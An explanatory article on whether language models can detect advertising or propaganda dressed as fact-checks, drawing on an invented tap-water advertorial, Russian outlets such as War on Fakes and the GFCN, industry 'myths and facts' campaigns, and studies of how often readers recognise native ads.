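# Can language models recognize persuasion disguised as fact-checking or debunking?

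## What is a disguised fact-check, and how does it differ from an honest correction?

A fact-check is a published check of a specific claim against evidence, ending in a verdict such as "true", "false" or "missing context". Advertisers and propagandists can copy its familiar format of a quoted claim, a label and a list of sources. A disguised fact-check is a text that looks like a fact-check or debunking but mainly aims to promote a product, an organisation or a position, and hides or plays down that aim. Many people now ask a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to summarise an article or check a claim, and the answer depends partly on whether the model recognizes such a text. No published benchmark appears to test exactly this ability, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks.

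### The honest forms and the paid ones

*The commitments of the Code of Principles*, from the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), is close to a rulebook for fact-checkers. The network's assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria. Signatories must apply the same standard of evidence whoever made the claim, and present the evidence for and against it. They may not campaign on the issues they check. They must name their larger funders and disclose, within the fact-check, any commercial relationship that a reader might reasonably think could influence the finding.

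Debunking means refuting a false belief by stating it, saying it is wrong and explaining why. Unlike a fact-checker, who may find that a claim is true, a debunker knows the verdict before starting and doesn't have to be neutral. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide by 22 researchers (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), recommends a four-part order: state the fact, warn that a myth is coming and mention it once, explain how the myth misleads, then restate the fact. This method is meant to change people's minds, and anyone can use it.

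Native advertising is paid content made to match the look and style of the material around it, and an advertorial is native advertising written as an article. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of news sites, distinguishes more strictly between the native ad, which the reader clicks, and the advertorial, the article-like page where the reader lands. Many native ads lead to an ordinary product page instead. A disclosure is a label or statement that tells the reader that someone paid for the content, and who.

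Some disguised fact-checks are advertorials, but the two categories are not the same. A paid travel guide is an advertorial even if it doesn't debunk a myth. A disguised fact-check can also promote a political position without anyone buying an ad, as on the pro-Kremlin channels described in DFRLab's *How Russia employs fake fact-checking in its disinformation arsenal*.

### An invented example, sentence by sentence

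In an invented example, a filter pitcher company called Fennmoor pays an online home magazine to run a piece called "Tap water myths, debunked" in the magazine's usual layout, with no label marking it as an advertisement.

| | Sentence | Its job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Misinformation about tap water is everywhere, and some of it could hurt your family." | Warning about misinformation, with the writer cast as the reader's protector |
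| 2 | "Myth: boiling your water gets rid of lead." | Naming of a real error |
| 3 | "It doesn't. Lead is a metal, and it stays in the pot." | Accurate refutation |
| 4 | "Myth: water within legal limits needs no filter." | Naming of a second "myth", in fact a disputed judgment |
| 5 | "Legal limits are a compromise with cost, and the official health goal for lead is zero." | True evidence, too weak for the conclusion |
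| 6 | "So don't be fooled by people who tell you your water is fine." | Second warning, aimed at anyone who might disagree |
| 7 | "A Fennmoor pitcher, certified to reduce lead, takes the worry out of every glass." | The product as remedy |

Sentences 2 and 3 are a good debunking. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Basic Information about Lead in Drinking Water*, boiling does not remove lead, but a filter certified for lead can reduce it. A reader who looks this up will find that Fennmoor got it right, and will probably trust the next item a little more.

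The next item differs in that some evidence supports Fennmoor. The EPA's health goal for lead is zero, and the agency weighs cost and feasibility when it sets most enforceable limits. For lead, it sets no limit at the individual tap. Instead, a water system must take further steps if more than 10 percent of its samples exceed 15 parts per billion, so a system can comply while some kitchen taps exceed that figure. KSL NewsRadio's *Do you really need a water filter?* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes an analyst at a water-testing company who filters water that is already below the federal limits, to reduce long-term exposure. But the same story quotes Gregory Pierce of the University of California, Los Angeles, who says a filter is unnecessary in "90-plus percent of the United States". *About Choosing Home Water Filters*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also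 advises readers that they may not need a filter if their water contains no harmful germs or chemicals.

These people mostly agree about the chemistry but disagree about how much money and trouble avoiding a small risk is worth, which no laboratory result can settle. By calling the question a "myth", Fennmoor's copywriter applies to sentence 4 a verdict that was justified only for sentence 2.

Sentence 6 resembles inoculation, which means warning people about a misleading argument or tactic before they meet it so that they resist it better. Lewandowsky and colleagues also report that corrections work best when people suspect the source of the misinformation or the intent behind it. Fennmoor uses both findings for its own benefit. It teaches readers to suspect anyone who tells them their water is fine, possibly including their own utility, without mentioning its own interest in warning them.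 Sentence 7 then appears where an honest debunker would restate the fact.

Fennmoor's omissions matter as much as its claims. It never suggests testing the water first, which the EPA says costs $20 to $100, or reading the utility's free annual report. It also doesn't mention that some filters remove fluoride, which the CDC lists among the beneficial chemicals a household can lose.

A reader or a program probably can't identify a disguised fact-check by tone alone. In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) ran an automatic detector of persuasion techniques (named rhetorical devices, such as loaded language or appeal to authority) on three collections of genuine debunks. These were about two million Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write under posts; 681,346 debunks from fact-checking organisations around the world; and a smaller set from EUvsDisinfo, a project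 on pro-Kremlin disinformation. The detector found persuasion techniques in all three. Appeals to authority, casting doubt and attacks on reputation were more common in the worldwide professional collection than in the volunteers' notes. Some of the detected techniques may come from the myths themselves, since debunkers have to quote what they are debunking. Even so, a detector that treats persuasive wording as the sign of a disguised fact-check will flag a lot of honest work.

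### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Readers can ask four questions about a text: whether its claims are true, whether it leaves out anything important, who gains if they believe it, and whether it discloses that interest. People tend to confuse these questions, assuming that a text is false because it's an ad, or fine because it's accurate. The answers can vary independently, as four texts about the same tap water show.

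| Text | Claims true? | Important omission about water? | Who gains? | Interest disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent fact-check of "boiling removes lead" | Yes | No | No seller | Funders and ties published |
| Fennmoor's correction of the boiling myth, with advice to test first, labelled as its advertisement | Yes | No | Fennmoor | Yes |
| The same correction, run as a magazine article without the label | Yes | No | Fennmoor | No |
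| "Tap water myths, debunked" | Partly: a judgment passes for a fact | Yes | Fennmoor | No |

Only "Tap water myths, debunked" misleads readers about water. Every sentence in the unlabelled correction is true, but it is still a disguised fact-check because it misleads readers about its source.

Regulators take much the same view. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission explain in a guide for businesses that the agency treats a misleadingly formatted ad as deceptive even if its product claims are true, because knowing something is an ad affects whether people engage with it and how much weight they give it. In one of their examples, which is close to Fennmoor's piece, a shoe company's ad in a fitness magazine, headed "Running Gear Up: Mistakes to Avoid", mixes training tips with a recommendation of the company's shoes. The staff say this ad needs a clear label. The European Union's rule,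 which Papadogiannakis and colleagues quote, also bans editorial content that a trader has paid for to promote a product "without making that clear".

If "Tap water myths, debunked" had "Advertisement by Fennmoor" across the top, it would no longer be disguised, but it would still mislead people about whether they need a filter.

A company can also pay for an article that doesn't promote its products. In another FTC example, the same shoe company pays for an article on beautiful places to vacation. The staff do not count it as an advertisement because it promotes none of the company's shoes. They do count "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen", an article paid for by a kitchen-cabinet company, because most of its pictures show the company's products. Judging the "main purpose" of a text, as the definition of a disguised fact-check requires, similarly means considering the whole text, and reasonable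 people will sometimes disagree.

### Why an interest does not make a correction false

Boiling does not remove lead from water, and this is true even when a filter company says it. A company like Fennmoor may know this better than most, and it has good reason to publicise it. Its commercial interest does affect which errors it chooses to correct. Fennmoor will readily correct errors that keep people from buying filters, but it is unlikely to correct the belief that every home needs one.

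It also affects how much the company's bare word is worth, and a little arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a given home needs a filter or does not. Suppose too that an independent adviser would recommend one in 90 percent of the homes that need it and 10 percent of the homes that don't. The adviser's recommendation is then nine times as likely if the home needs a filter, and the reader's probability should rise from 50 to 90 percent. Fennmoor, say, would recommend one in 95 percent of the homes that need it and 80 percent of those that don't. Its recommendation should move the reader from 50 percent to about 54. (The numbers are made up.)

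So it makes sense to give less weight to claims that rest on an interested source's word. That doesn't make the source's recommendation evidence against filters, and it barely affects the claim about boiling, which anyone can check with the EPA.

### What "recognize" could mean for a model

If someone pastes Fennmoor's article into a chatbot, the model might answer "yes" when asked "Is this advertising?" It might also mention the commercial interest behind the article without being asked, when the person only wants a summary or advice on which pitcher to buy. Or it might rely less on the article, so that its advice about filters changes little after reading it. A model could do any one of these and fail at the others.

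In medicine, models can fail to mention a problem during a narrow task even though they flag it when asked for all findings. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each containing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that can stop the heart). The models mentioned the dangerous finding practically every time when asked to report all clinically significant findings, but when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in between 8 percent (GPT-4o) and 53 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) of cases. A reader who asks which pitcher to buy also gives the model a narrow task. It is still a guess that the radiology result applies to advertising, and a sponsor's interest may be harder to spot than a finding written into the case.

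A model can also flag a source as less reliable without relying on it less. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has the better record of being right. They asked models which source had the better record. Separately, they swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices between the rival claims shifted. GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time, yet its choices shifted by only 6.3 percentage points. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 98.8 percent and 33 points, and for GPT-6 Sol they were 100 percent and 100 points. The cue was a track record, which a model may well treat differently from a financial stake, but the result shows that one ability can't be inferred from the other.

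A model can question a figure and still endorse its source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, planted statistically impossible figures in a workplace chat where four sources gave conflicting estimates. In the business scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible figure in 29 percent of its reasoning traces, and in about half of those it endorsed the source anyway. When told to verify the statistics, several models trusted both the impossible figures and the valid ones less.

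That side effect would be serious in the case of Fennmoor's article. If a model rejected the whole text as suspect, its users would no longer learn from it that boiling does not remove lead. The model should keep sentence 3, treat sentence 4 as an open question and give sentence 7 very little weight.

Three measures track this kind of over-suspicion when the task is flagging. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are disguised fact-checks. Recall is the share of disguised fact-checks that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts, including honest fact-checks, that the model flags. If 20 of 100 texts are disguised fact-checks, and a model flags 24 texts and is right about 18, its precision is 75 percent, its recall is 90 percent, and its false positive rate is 6 out of 80, or 7.5 percent.

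Recall is of little use without the other two measures. When Pradhan and Goley asked their six models for a statistical review of single claims, every model criticised every valid claim along with the flawed ones, so the researchers had to count only the answers that named the specific flaw.

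## Who uses the form of a fact-check to persuade, and does it change beliefs?

Governments and companies have published plenty of real material like Fennmoor's fictional tap-water article. The Russian cases are the best documented, because the war in Ukraine gave journalists a reason to examine hundreds of items one by one. The commercial cases are more scattered, and many are not disguised.

### War on Fakes

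War on Fakes is a Russian network of websites and Telegram channels that appeared in February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to TIME's *Unmasking the Man Behind One of Russia's Most Popular Propaganda Channels*, it had half a million followers within a week and was soon averaging 20 million views a day. By May, DFRLab had counted at least seven sister channels, websites in six languages, and more than 700,000 subscribers to the main channel. The foreign audience was much smaller, and most of the channels in other languages stopped posting that summer because they weren't gaining subscribers.

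According to *It's fake!* (Alyukov and Zavadskaya, 2024), the network's writers pick a claim that embarrasses the Russian government, label it "fake", set another account beside it as the "truth", and add pictures or links that supposedly support that account. Similar channels stamp a big red "Fake" across photographs and mark points of interest on satellite images, as genuine open-source investigators do.

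Much of the subject matter is mundane. *Happenstance* (2022), a study of Russian state narratives online, grouped the website's early articles by topic and found 58 about Ukrainians spreading misinformation on social media, 16 about destroyed buildings and 15 about Western propaganda, but only five that mentioned American-funded biological weapons. A typical item denied a Telegram rumour that the Russian army had destroyed a food depot, which an honest fact-checker might well investigate too.

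DFRLab sorts the output of such channels into three kinds: checks that are true or partly true, false checks of real news, and refutations of "Ukrainian disinformation" that no Ukrainian source ever spread. BBC Monitoring, quoted in *Analysing State-Backed Propaganda Websites* (2023), likewise judged that some of the network's fact-checks are genuine but that most of the content is Russian talking points that don't survive scrutiny. Nobody seems to have published what share of the output each kind makes up.

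GIJN's *How a Purported Fact-Checking Site Spreads Russian Propaganda* republishes the most detailed review, by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. PolitiFact examined more than 380 of War on Fakes' English-language items from March to July 2022 and found them "rife with falsehoods". Some are easy to refute. For example, War on Fakes argued that Russia could not have hit the Kramatorsk train station, where a missile killed 52 civilians, because its army wasn't using Tochka missiles in Ukraine. Amnesty International had already documented a Russian Tochka strike from the first day of the invasion.

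Others, like Fennmoor's article, start from something accurate. After Russian troops left Bucha, a town near Kyiv, photographers found dead civilians in the streets. War on Fakes correctly pointed out that one body's position differed between news photographs, and concluded that someone had arranged the bodies to frame Russia. But Ukrainian soldiers had been moving bodies off the road because they feared the Russians had mined them, and satellite images showed bodies on those streets from 11 March, while Russian troops still held the town.

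PolitiFact also found that War on Fakes contradicted itself from one article to another. On 8 April, it said Ukrainian forces had hit the Kramatorsk station through an aiming error. The next day, it said they had hit it deliberately to stop residents from leaving. In March, it said there were no pregnant women in the Mariupol maternity hospital, but in April it mentioned pregnant women in the maternity ward. A model given only one of these articles cannot detect the contradiction.

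It would also have had trouble seeing who stood to gain. In 2022 the War on Fakes website said only that it belonged to "administrators of several Russian non-political Telegram channels", and it named no writers. Its backing became known later, from evidence outside the text. Logically, a British company that tracks disinformation, found the name of Timofey Vasiliev, a former journalist, in the site's registration records. In July 2023 the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1563* (2023) sanctioned Vasiliev and his employer, ANO Dialog, a non-profit that the Council describes as closely linked to Russia's presidential administration. War on Fakes had quoted Vasiliev as an expert in at least one of its fact-checks in August 2022, before the public knew that he ran it.

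A model trained on later reporting may recognize a War on Fakes article from the outlet's name alone. That is useful, but recognizing an article from an outlet that nobody has investigated yet takes a different skill.

### The Global Fact-Checking Network

In November 2024, ANO Dialog and TASS, the Russian state news agency, announced the Global Fact-Checking Network (GFCN), whose website opened in April 2025. Its acronym is one letter away from that of the IFCN, whose code of principles sets the standard for independent fact-checkers. The GFCN has a looser code. Rosauro (2025), writing for the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Lupa, found that this code has no criteria for citing sources, treats fact-checking as a matter of national sovereignty and admits private individuals as members.

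Of the 60 items the network had published by 22 August 2025, Rosauro counted 20 about its own initiatives and reports, 19 fact-checks, 16 analyses of disinformation and the media, and five about artificial intelligence and fact-checking technology. Seventeen items attacked the European Union. The network most often criticised the press, with at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and social media platforms. In a separate count, Reporters Without Borders found that at least 15 of 39 articles mainly promoted the network and its members, according to Nilsson-Julien's Euronews article *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives*.

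The individual articles go wrong in several ways:

- **False figures.** An article on the Romanian elections said that only 22 percent of Romanians supported aid to refugees, and cited a 2024 Eurobarometer survey. DW's *Fact check* (2025) looked up the survey and found much higher support for EU policies on Ukraine.
- **A true fact that proves too little.** Another article named the Soros family as the "shadow organizer" of protests against Donald Trump. Two of the groups involved had indeed received grants from the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded, but for general programmes, and they had dozens of other funders.
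- **A refutation of something nobody claimed.** One of the first checks rebutted a supposed report in *The Sun*, a British tabloid, of an attempt to assassinate Vladimir Putin. *The Sun* had written about a burning limousine and had not called it an attack. The author signed as "Timofey V" and held what appears to be the same post at ANO Dialog that the EU's sanctions list gives for Vasiliev.
- **Doubt with nothing in its place.** The Spanish fact-checker Maldita had used a Kyiv polling institute to refute Trump's statement that only 4 percent of Ukrainians supported President Zelensky. The GFCN dismissed the poll because the institute had conducted it by telephone, and offered no better one.

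Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, told Lupa that the network is independent and that critics should name the publications and say what in them is untrue. That is a fair demand, and DW met it in the Romanian case. But readers also need to ask other questions, such as what an article leaves out. Nilsson-Julien describes an article that called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol "legal" and omitted both the occupation and the forced displacement of residents. It ended with a note that the text reflected the author's personal position, although the network's code bars fact-checkers from expressing personal opinions.

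The GFCN is more open about its sponsors than War on Fakes was. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman presented it at a press conference, so anyone who looks up the network will quickly find out who is behind it. But a reader who sees only a headline and a verdict, or a chatbot's summary of them, won't learn who the sponsors are.

*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) mentions a similar case involving fact-checkers linked to the Iranian government, who found AI-altered photographs of protests and presented them as evidence that the protests themselves were staged. As with the bodies in Bucha, they drew a conclusion that didn't follow from a correct observation. Asmolov also quotes the head of TASS as saying that the GFCN uses AI to identify false information, but treats this as a statement of intent because it doesn't show that any such system works.

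### An experiment in wartime Russia

Do people believe these things? Zavadskaya and Alyukov, in *It's not that simple, we don't know the whole truth*, ran what seems to be the first experiment on the question. They preregistered it, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. The survey reached 2,949 people in Russia in September and October 2023. (Polskie Radio's *Russian fake fact-checking sites help spread Kremlin lies, Polish expert says* (2026) gives the figure as 3,900, but the researchers' own publications have 2,949.)

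Each participant read a news story from an invented Telegram channel called "Our Town". The story covered either a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or inflation in Russia, and took either a pro-government or an anti-government line. Four of the eight groups read only the story, while the other four also read a fact-check from the opposite side that called it fake. The researchers modelled the pro-government fact-checks on War on Fakes and the anti-government ones on Provereno.Media, an independent Russian fact-checker. Participants then answered questions about how credible the story was, how much they trusted the media, and who was to blame for the war.

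| Outcome | Change when a fact-check was added |
|---|---|
| Credibility of the news story, all fact-checks together | Down 0.25 points |
| Credibility of the anti-government missile story, after a pro-government fact-check | Down 0.47 points |
| Trust in the media | No detectable change |
| Blame placed on Russia, Ukraine or the West | No detectable change |
| Agreement that the war is too complicated to say who is to blame (scale from −2 to 2) | Up 0.15 points |
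| The same, among people critical of Putin | Up 0.36 points |

Participants rated the stories' credibility at about 2.5 out of 4 on average, so a fall of a quarter of a point is modest but real. The imitation of War on Fakes about the missile attack had roughly twice the effect of any other fact-check in the study; the others lowered credibility by 0.16 to 0.24 points. Zavadskaya and Alyukov suggest that it drew on national pride by presenting criticism of the attack as an insult to Russia, but they couldn't test this with only two topics.

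The last two rows of the table are the most interesting but the least certain. Reading a story and its rebuttal made critics of the government, but not other readers, more inclined to say that the war was too complicated to assign blame. The researchers tentatively suggest that uncertainty may give critics an excuse to avoid a judgment that could be dangerous to express, but the experiment did not measure this motive. The effect is statistically significant only for all the fact-checks together, and it just misses the usual threshold for each of the two missile fact-checks separately.

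Honest-looking fact-checks from the opposition worked in the same way. They lowered the credibility of pro-government stories and made the matter seem more complicated. Alyukov and Zavadskaya argue that this challenges the hope that truth is inherently more persuasive. That may be a little strong given that participants had one exposure to an unfamiliar channel, but nothing in the data contradicts it.

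The experiment can't show whether the *form* of the fact-check caused the effect, because it compared a story alone with a story plus a fact-check, and had no group that read a plain denial with the same content but without the "fake" label, the links and the pictures. Some of the effect, perhaps most of it, may come from hearing the other side. The researchers also gave the fact-checks more "thumbs up" than the news stories, although they think this made little difference. They did not ask whether participants recognized the pro-government fact-checks as propaganda, or whether knowing who made them would have weakened the effect.

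Genuine fact-checks also seem to change people's beliefs about particular stories more easily than their loyalties. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports experiments in five countries in late 2022. The fact-checks reduced belief in false pro-Kremlin claims, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but did not change which side people supported.

### Companies, myths and "education"

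Trade associations have long used the "myths and facts" format. In 2008 the US Corn Refiners Association began an advertising campaign for high-fructose corn syrup, which many Americans had come to consider worse than sugar. In one of its television commercials, a character who has heard bad things about the syrup can't say what they are, and learns that it is made from corn and is fine in moderation, like sugar. The comparison had some basis, since the American Medical Association concluded the same year that the syrup didn't appear to contribute to obesity more than other caloric sweeteners. But it also suited the refiners, because it left aside how much of either sweetener people should eat.

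Industry-funded education bodies are harder to recognise as persuasion than the commercials, because they present themselves as sources of health information. Petticrew, Maani Hessari and colleagues (2018), in *How alcohol industry organisations mislead the public about alcohol and cancer*, examined what more than two dozen such bodies and similar organisations told the public. Most misrepresented the evidence on alcohol and cancer. Some denied or left out the link, some mentioned it but distorted the risk, and some steered the discussion toward other causes. The misrepresentation focused particularly on breast cancer, one of the most common cancers that alcohol makes more likely.

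*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) tested the third of these tactics in five randomized trials on the risks of alcohol, tobacco, fossil fuels and sugary drinks. Across the trials, 3,284 participants read a message from an industry-sponsored organisation and 3,297 read one from an independent organisation. The researchers then checked whether participants were unsure about the risk or sure of something false.

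The odds of being unsure or wrong were 1.6 times as high after an industry-sponsored message as after an independent one (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). For example, if 20 in 100 readers of the independent messages were unsure or wrong, about 29 in 100 readers of the industry messages would be. The odds ratio was highest, at 2.24, among people who said they knew little about the subject, and was 1.28 among those who called themselves very knowledgeable.

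These trials did not test debunking. The industry messages used "alternative causation" arguments, which play down a product's role in a disease by pointing to other things that can cause it. A company could easily put the same argument into a myths-and-facts page (the "myth" being that its product causes the disease), but Maani and colleagues didn't measure whether that would make it more or less convincing. Their result does support the concern about omission. A message made largely of true statements about other causes can still leave readers less well informed about the product's role.

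### Why answering an objection persuades

Research on "two-sided" messages comes closer to the debunking form. A one-sided message gives only the arguments for its own position, while a two-sided message also mentions arguments against it. It can refute those opposing arguments, as a debunking always does, or simply acknowledge them.

O'Keefe (1999), in *How to handle opposing arguments in persuasive messages*, combined about a hundred comparisons. Messages that raised an objection and refuted it were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, while those that raised an objection without refuting it were somewhat less persuasive. The differences were small, with a correlation of about 0.08 for refutation. Refutation plausibly helps because it answers the reader's objection before the reader can use it. Bringing up the other side may also make the writer look fair, even if they chose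 its weakest version.

In advertising, however, O'Keefe found that refuting objections gave no reliable advantage in persuasion over one-sided advertisements. Advertisements that admitted a drawback without refuting it were more credible than one-sided ones, but not reliably more persuasive. A later meta-analysis, *Two-sided advertising* (Eisend, 2006), was more favourable to two-sided advertisements, which in this research usually admit some weakness in the product. It found that such admissions made the source more credible and, to a lesser extent, improved attitudes to the brand.

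O'Keefe attributes the difference to people's expectations. They assume that an advertiser will say only good things, so an admission surprises them and counts in the advertiser's favour, while a refutation is what they expect.

This suggests why a company might want to hide that its article is an advertisement. Readers who take "Tap water myths, debunked" for a magazine article may respond to it as they would to any other non-advertising message, where refutation makes a message more persuasive. If they see Fennmoor's name at the top, that benefit may disappear. This is an inference from two separate bodies of results. A direct test would show people the same refutation with and without the label, and compare it with a one-sided version.

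### The case for interested corrections

*Debunking Misinformation About Consumer Products* (Fong, Guo and Rao, 2024) provides the best argument against having language models disregard any correction that a company or government profits from, a rule the evidence so far might seem to support. The paper studies widespread false claims about aluminium in deodorant, fluoride in toothpaste and genetically modified organisms in food.

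False claims about these ingredients are often profitable too. A company that sells aluminium-free deodorant gains when shoppers believe aluminium is dangerous, and a company that sells ordinary deodorant gains when someone corrects that belief. Regulators and journalists also publish corrections, but they can't cover every claim on every package, which leaves some for competitors to correct.

The researchers used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between products that differ in price and other features. Researchers can work out from these choices how much a buyer would pay for a feature. Participants saw real examples of misinformation and of debunking. The misinformation lowered what people were willing to pay for products with the ingredient in question, and debunking partly reversed this drop.

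The debunking helped sales by correcting mistaken beliefs, rather than merely by reassuring people who had never believed the false claim. Reassurance alone could also have helped sales, but it would have done little for anyone who was misinformed. A manufacturer that pays for an accurate correction can therefore profit from it while leaving its customers better informed.

Fong, Guo and Rao also discuss why companies may choose not to correct a false belief. A company can cater to the belief instead, for example by launching an aluminium-free deodorant. If platforms and AI systems treated every correction from an interested party as manipulation, they would make debunking even less attractive. They would also favour whoever spoke first, because only the competitor's reply would look like a disguised fact-check, even though the seller who spread the false claim had just as large an interest.

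The simple rule is reasonable for claims that nobody else has examined, such as a company's private test of its own product, because a model that can't tell accurate corrections from inaccurate ones is safer ignoring them. But these corrections were accurate, and a model can check a statement about fluoride against independent sources, just as it can the one about boiling water. The risk of trusting an inaccurate correction is therefore a poor reason to ignore the fluoride statement.

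## How well do people recognize advertising written as an article?

In most experiments, most readers don't notice that an advertisement written as an article is an advertisement, even when the page carries a label. Anyone can check a company's statement about fluoride, for example, but readers have little reason to do so if they don't notice that a company is behind it.

### What changes when a reader notices

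Marketing researchers usually describe this moment using terms from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a theory of how people cope with attempts to persuade them. As *The Washing Knowledge Model* by Nielsen, Bellger and Siems summarizes it, a person facing such an attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge. Topic knowledge is about the subject, and for a reader of Fennmoor's "Tap water myths, debunked" it might include the fact that boiling doesn't remove lead. Knowledge of the persuader covers the persuader's motives and expertise, such as the fact that Fennmoor sells filter pitchers. Persuasion knowledge is what the reader knows about how and why others try to persuade, for example that copywriters often describe a danger just before they offer the remedy.

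Friestad and Wright use the term "change of meaning" for what happens when a reader notices that a message is meant to persuade. Fennmoor's warning about misinformation reads at first like a journalist's concern, but once readers know who paid for it, they see it as the opening of a sales pitch.

Readers who notice the advertising don't necessarily reject the message. Nielsen and colleagues stress that "coping" covers any response that serves the reader's own goals. The four studies in *Beyond Skepticism* found that using persuasion knowledge can make a message more credible. Fennmoor, for example, probably knows a lot about lead, which could give readers a reason to trust its claims.

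But in the original theory, none of this begins until the reader recognizes the attempt to persuade. Nielsen and colleagues also cite work by Campbell and Kirmani on face-to-face selling, which found that customers were less likely to use their persuasion knowledge when the seller's motive was hidden and the situation was mentally demanding.

### Can a warning about manipulation hide a sales pitch?

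A text that warns readers against manipulation might keep them from recognizing that it is itself an attempt to persuade. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis directly.

Advertising may be harder to recognize when it is written as a fact-check. Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky, in *Native Advertising and Endorsement*, argue that people have expectations about what advertisements look like and become sceptical when something fits them. An article that opens by deploring misinformation fits their expectations of a fact-check instead. It also gives readers somebody else to suspect, and a reader who is busy doubting a water utility, for example, may feel careful enough already. Following a series of myths and refutations also takes concentration, which leaves less for wondering who paid for the article, if Campbell and Kirmani's result carries over to reading.

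The warning could also backfire on the advertiser, because someone who has just read that misinformation is everywhere may start to question the article they are reading.

Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky's experiment comes closest to testing this. They adapted a fitness magazine advertorial that promoted diet pills while warning against their abuse. In it, a spokeswoman wrote that the pills cause rapid weight loss ("no doubt about that") but that most buyers want them as "speed". The researchers labelled the piece "Sponsored Report", placed it between two other articles on a mock blog, and asked 598 people who wrote it. 27 percent chose the website's journalists and editors, 43 percent chose "someone else", and 29 percent didn't know.

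So more than half failed to say that an outsider wrote it. But no group read a version without the warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning misled anyone. The sample was also odd, because the participants came from marketing email lists and fewer than 1% of the people invited took part.

The same experiment showed that a small change of background can alter who readers think is speaking. When the spokeswoman appeared against a white background, 23 percent took her for some kind of medical expert. When the background was blue and looked like shelves of products, 60 percent did, and most of them guessed that she was a pharmacist. A layout of myths and facts might similarly lead readers to take a copywriter for an expert.

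### How many readers notice

Wojdynski and Evans (2016) ran two of the best-known experiments on articles with ordinary labels. According to the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*, people in the first experiment read two stories online, an editorial article and a native ad that quoted an executive of an invented company. The ad's label had one of four wordings and appeared in one of three positions. Only 17 of 242 people, or 7 percent, identified the ad as advertising. In the second experiment, which tracked readers' eye movements, 17 percent did.

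Amazeen and Wojdynski (2018), in *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions*, repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 800 US adults. They used a 515-word article about mobile banking that Bank of America had sponsored, and placed it on a page from Vox, the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*. Most participants saw the article with one of several labels. A small comparison group saw it presented as a reporter's story, with a separate display ad.

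After an unrelated task, the researchers asked participants whether there was any advertising on the page, and 48 percent said yes. They then asked these people where they had seen it and why they thought it was advertising, and counted only answers that referred to the article or the whole page. By that measure, 9 percent of those who had read the native ad recognized it. Younger and more educated people were more likely to recognize it.

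The gap between 48 and 9 percent shows how much the result depends on the question. People who answer "yes" may be guessing or thinking of a banner ad that wasn't there. Asking them to explain their answers removes the guesses, but it may also miss some readers who understood that the article was advertising. Amazeen and Wojdynski acknowledge that some participants may have thought "advertising" meant only display ads, and so never mentioned the article.

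Some readers report advertising even when there is none, as Amazeen and Muddiman (2017) found in *Saving media or trading on trust?*. They recruited 443 people online and showed some of them a real native ad, labelled "Sponsored Content", about how Ben & Jerry's turns ice cream into energy. Others saw nearly the same article with a reporter's byline and no mention of the brand. Among readers of the ad, 34 percent said the page contained advertising, but so did 21 percent of those who read the unbranded version. If half of all such pages carried a native ad, a "yes" would be right only about 62 percent of the time (34 / (34 + 21)).

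Of the 248 people who read the labelled version, 82 said there was advertising. About 19 of them, or 8 percent of the 248, mentioned the label. The share rises to about 20 percent if it includes those who gave other good reasons, such as the tone or the repeated brand name.

Figures are higher when people are asked more directly. In *Going Native*, Hyman and Franklyn showed people 16 native ads, 5 regular ads and 8 pieces of news or editorial content, and asked them which were paid for. Overall, 37 percent thought the native ads were paid content, compared with 81 percent for the regular ads.

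| Experiment | How the researchers asked | Share who recognized the native ad |
|---|---|---|
| Wojdynski and Evans | Was there advertising, and where? | 7% and 17% |
| Amazeen and Wojdynski | The same, with reasons | 9% |
| Amazeen and Muddiman | The same, counting only mentions of the label | About 8% |
| Amazeen and Muddiman | The same, counting other good reasons too | About 20% |
| Hyman and Franklyn | Is this paid content? | 37% |
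| Hoofnagle and Meleshinsky | Did the site's journalists write this, or someone else? | 43% |

The texts, labels and participants also differed, so the wording of the question explains only part of the spread. The last row may overstate recognition, since "someone else" could mean a freelance writer.

In research on native ads for restaurants, however, the people who responded to the ads seemed able to spot them (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2018). But a restaurant promotion is easier to recognize as advertising than an article about banking, and the ads also influenced people who never clicked, who were much more likely to call the restaurant than people who saw no ad.

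### Which labels help

Amazeen and Wojdynski independently varied the disclosure's wording, its visual prominence and whether the sponsor's logo appeared, so their results show roughly how much each affects recognition.

| Feature of the label | Recognition |
|---|---|
| "Partner content" | 3.4% |
| "Sponsored content" | 9.8% |
| "Paid advertisement from [sponsor]" | 12.0% |
| Small, pale grey text | 5.5% |
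| Large text in a red box | 11.0% |
| No logo | 6.6% |
| Logo | 10.5% |

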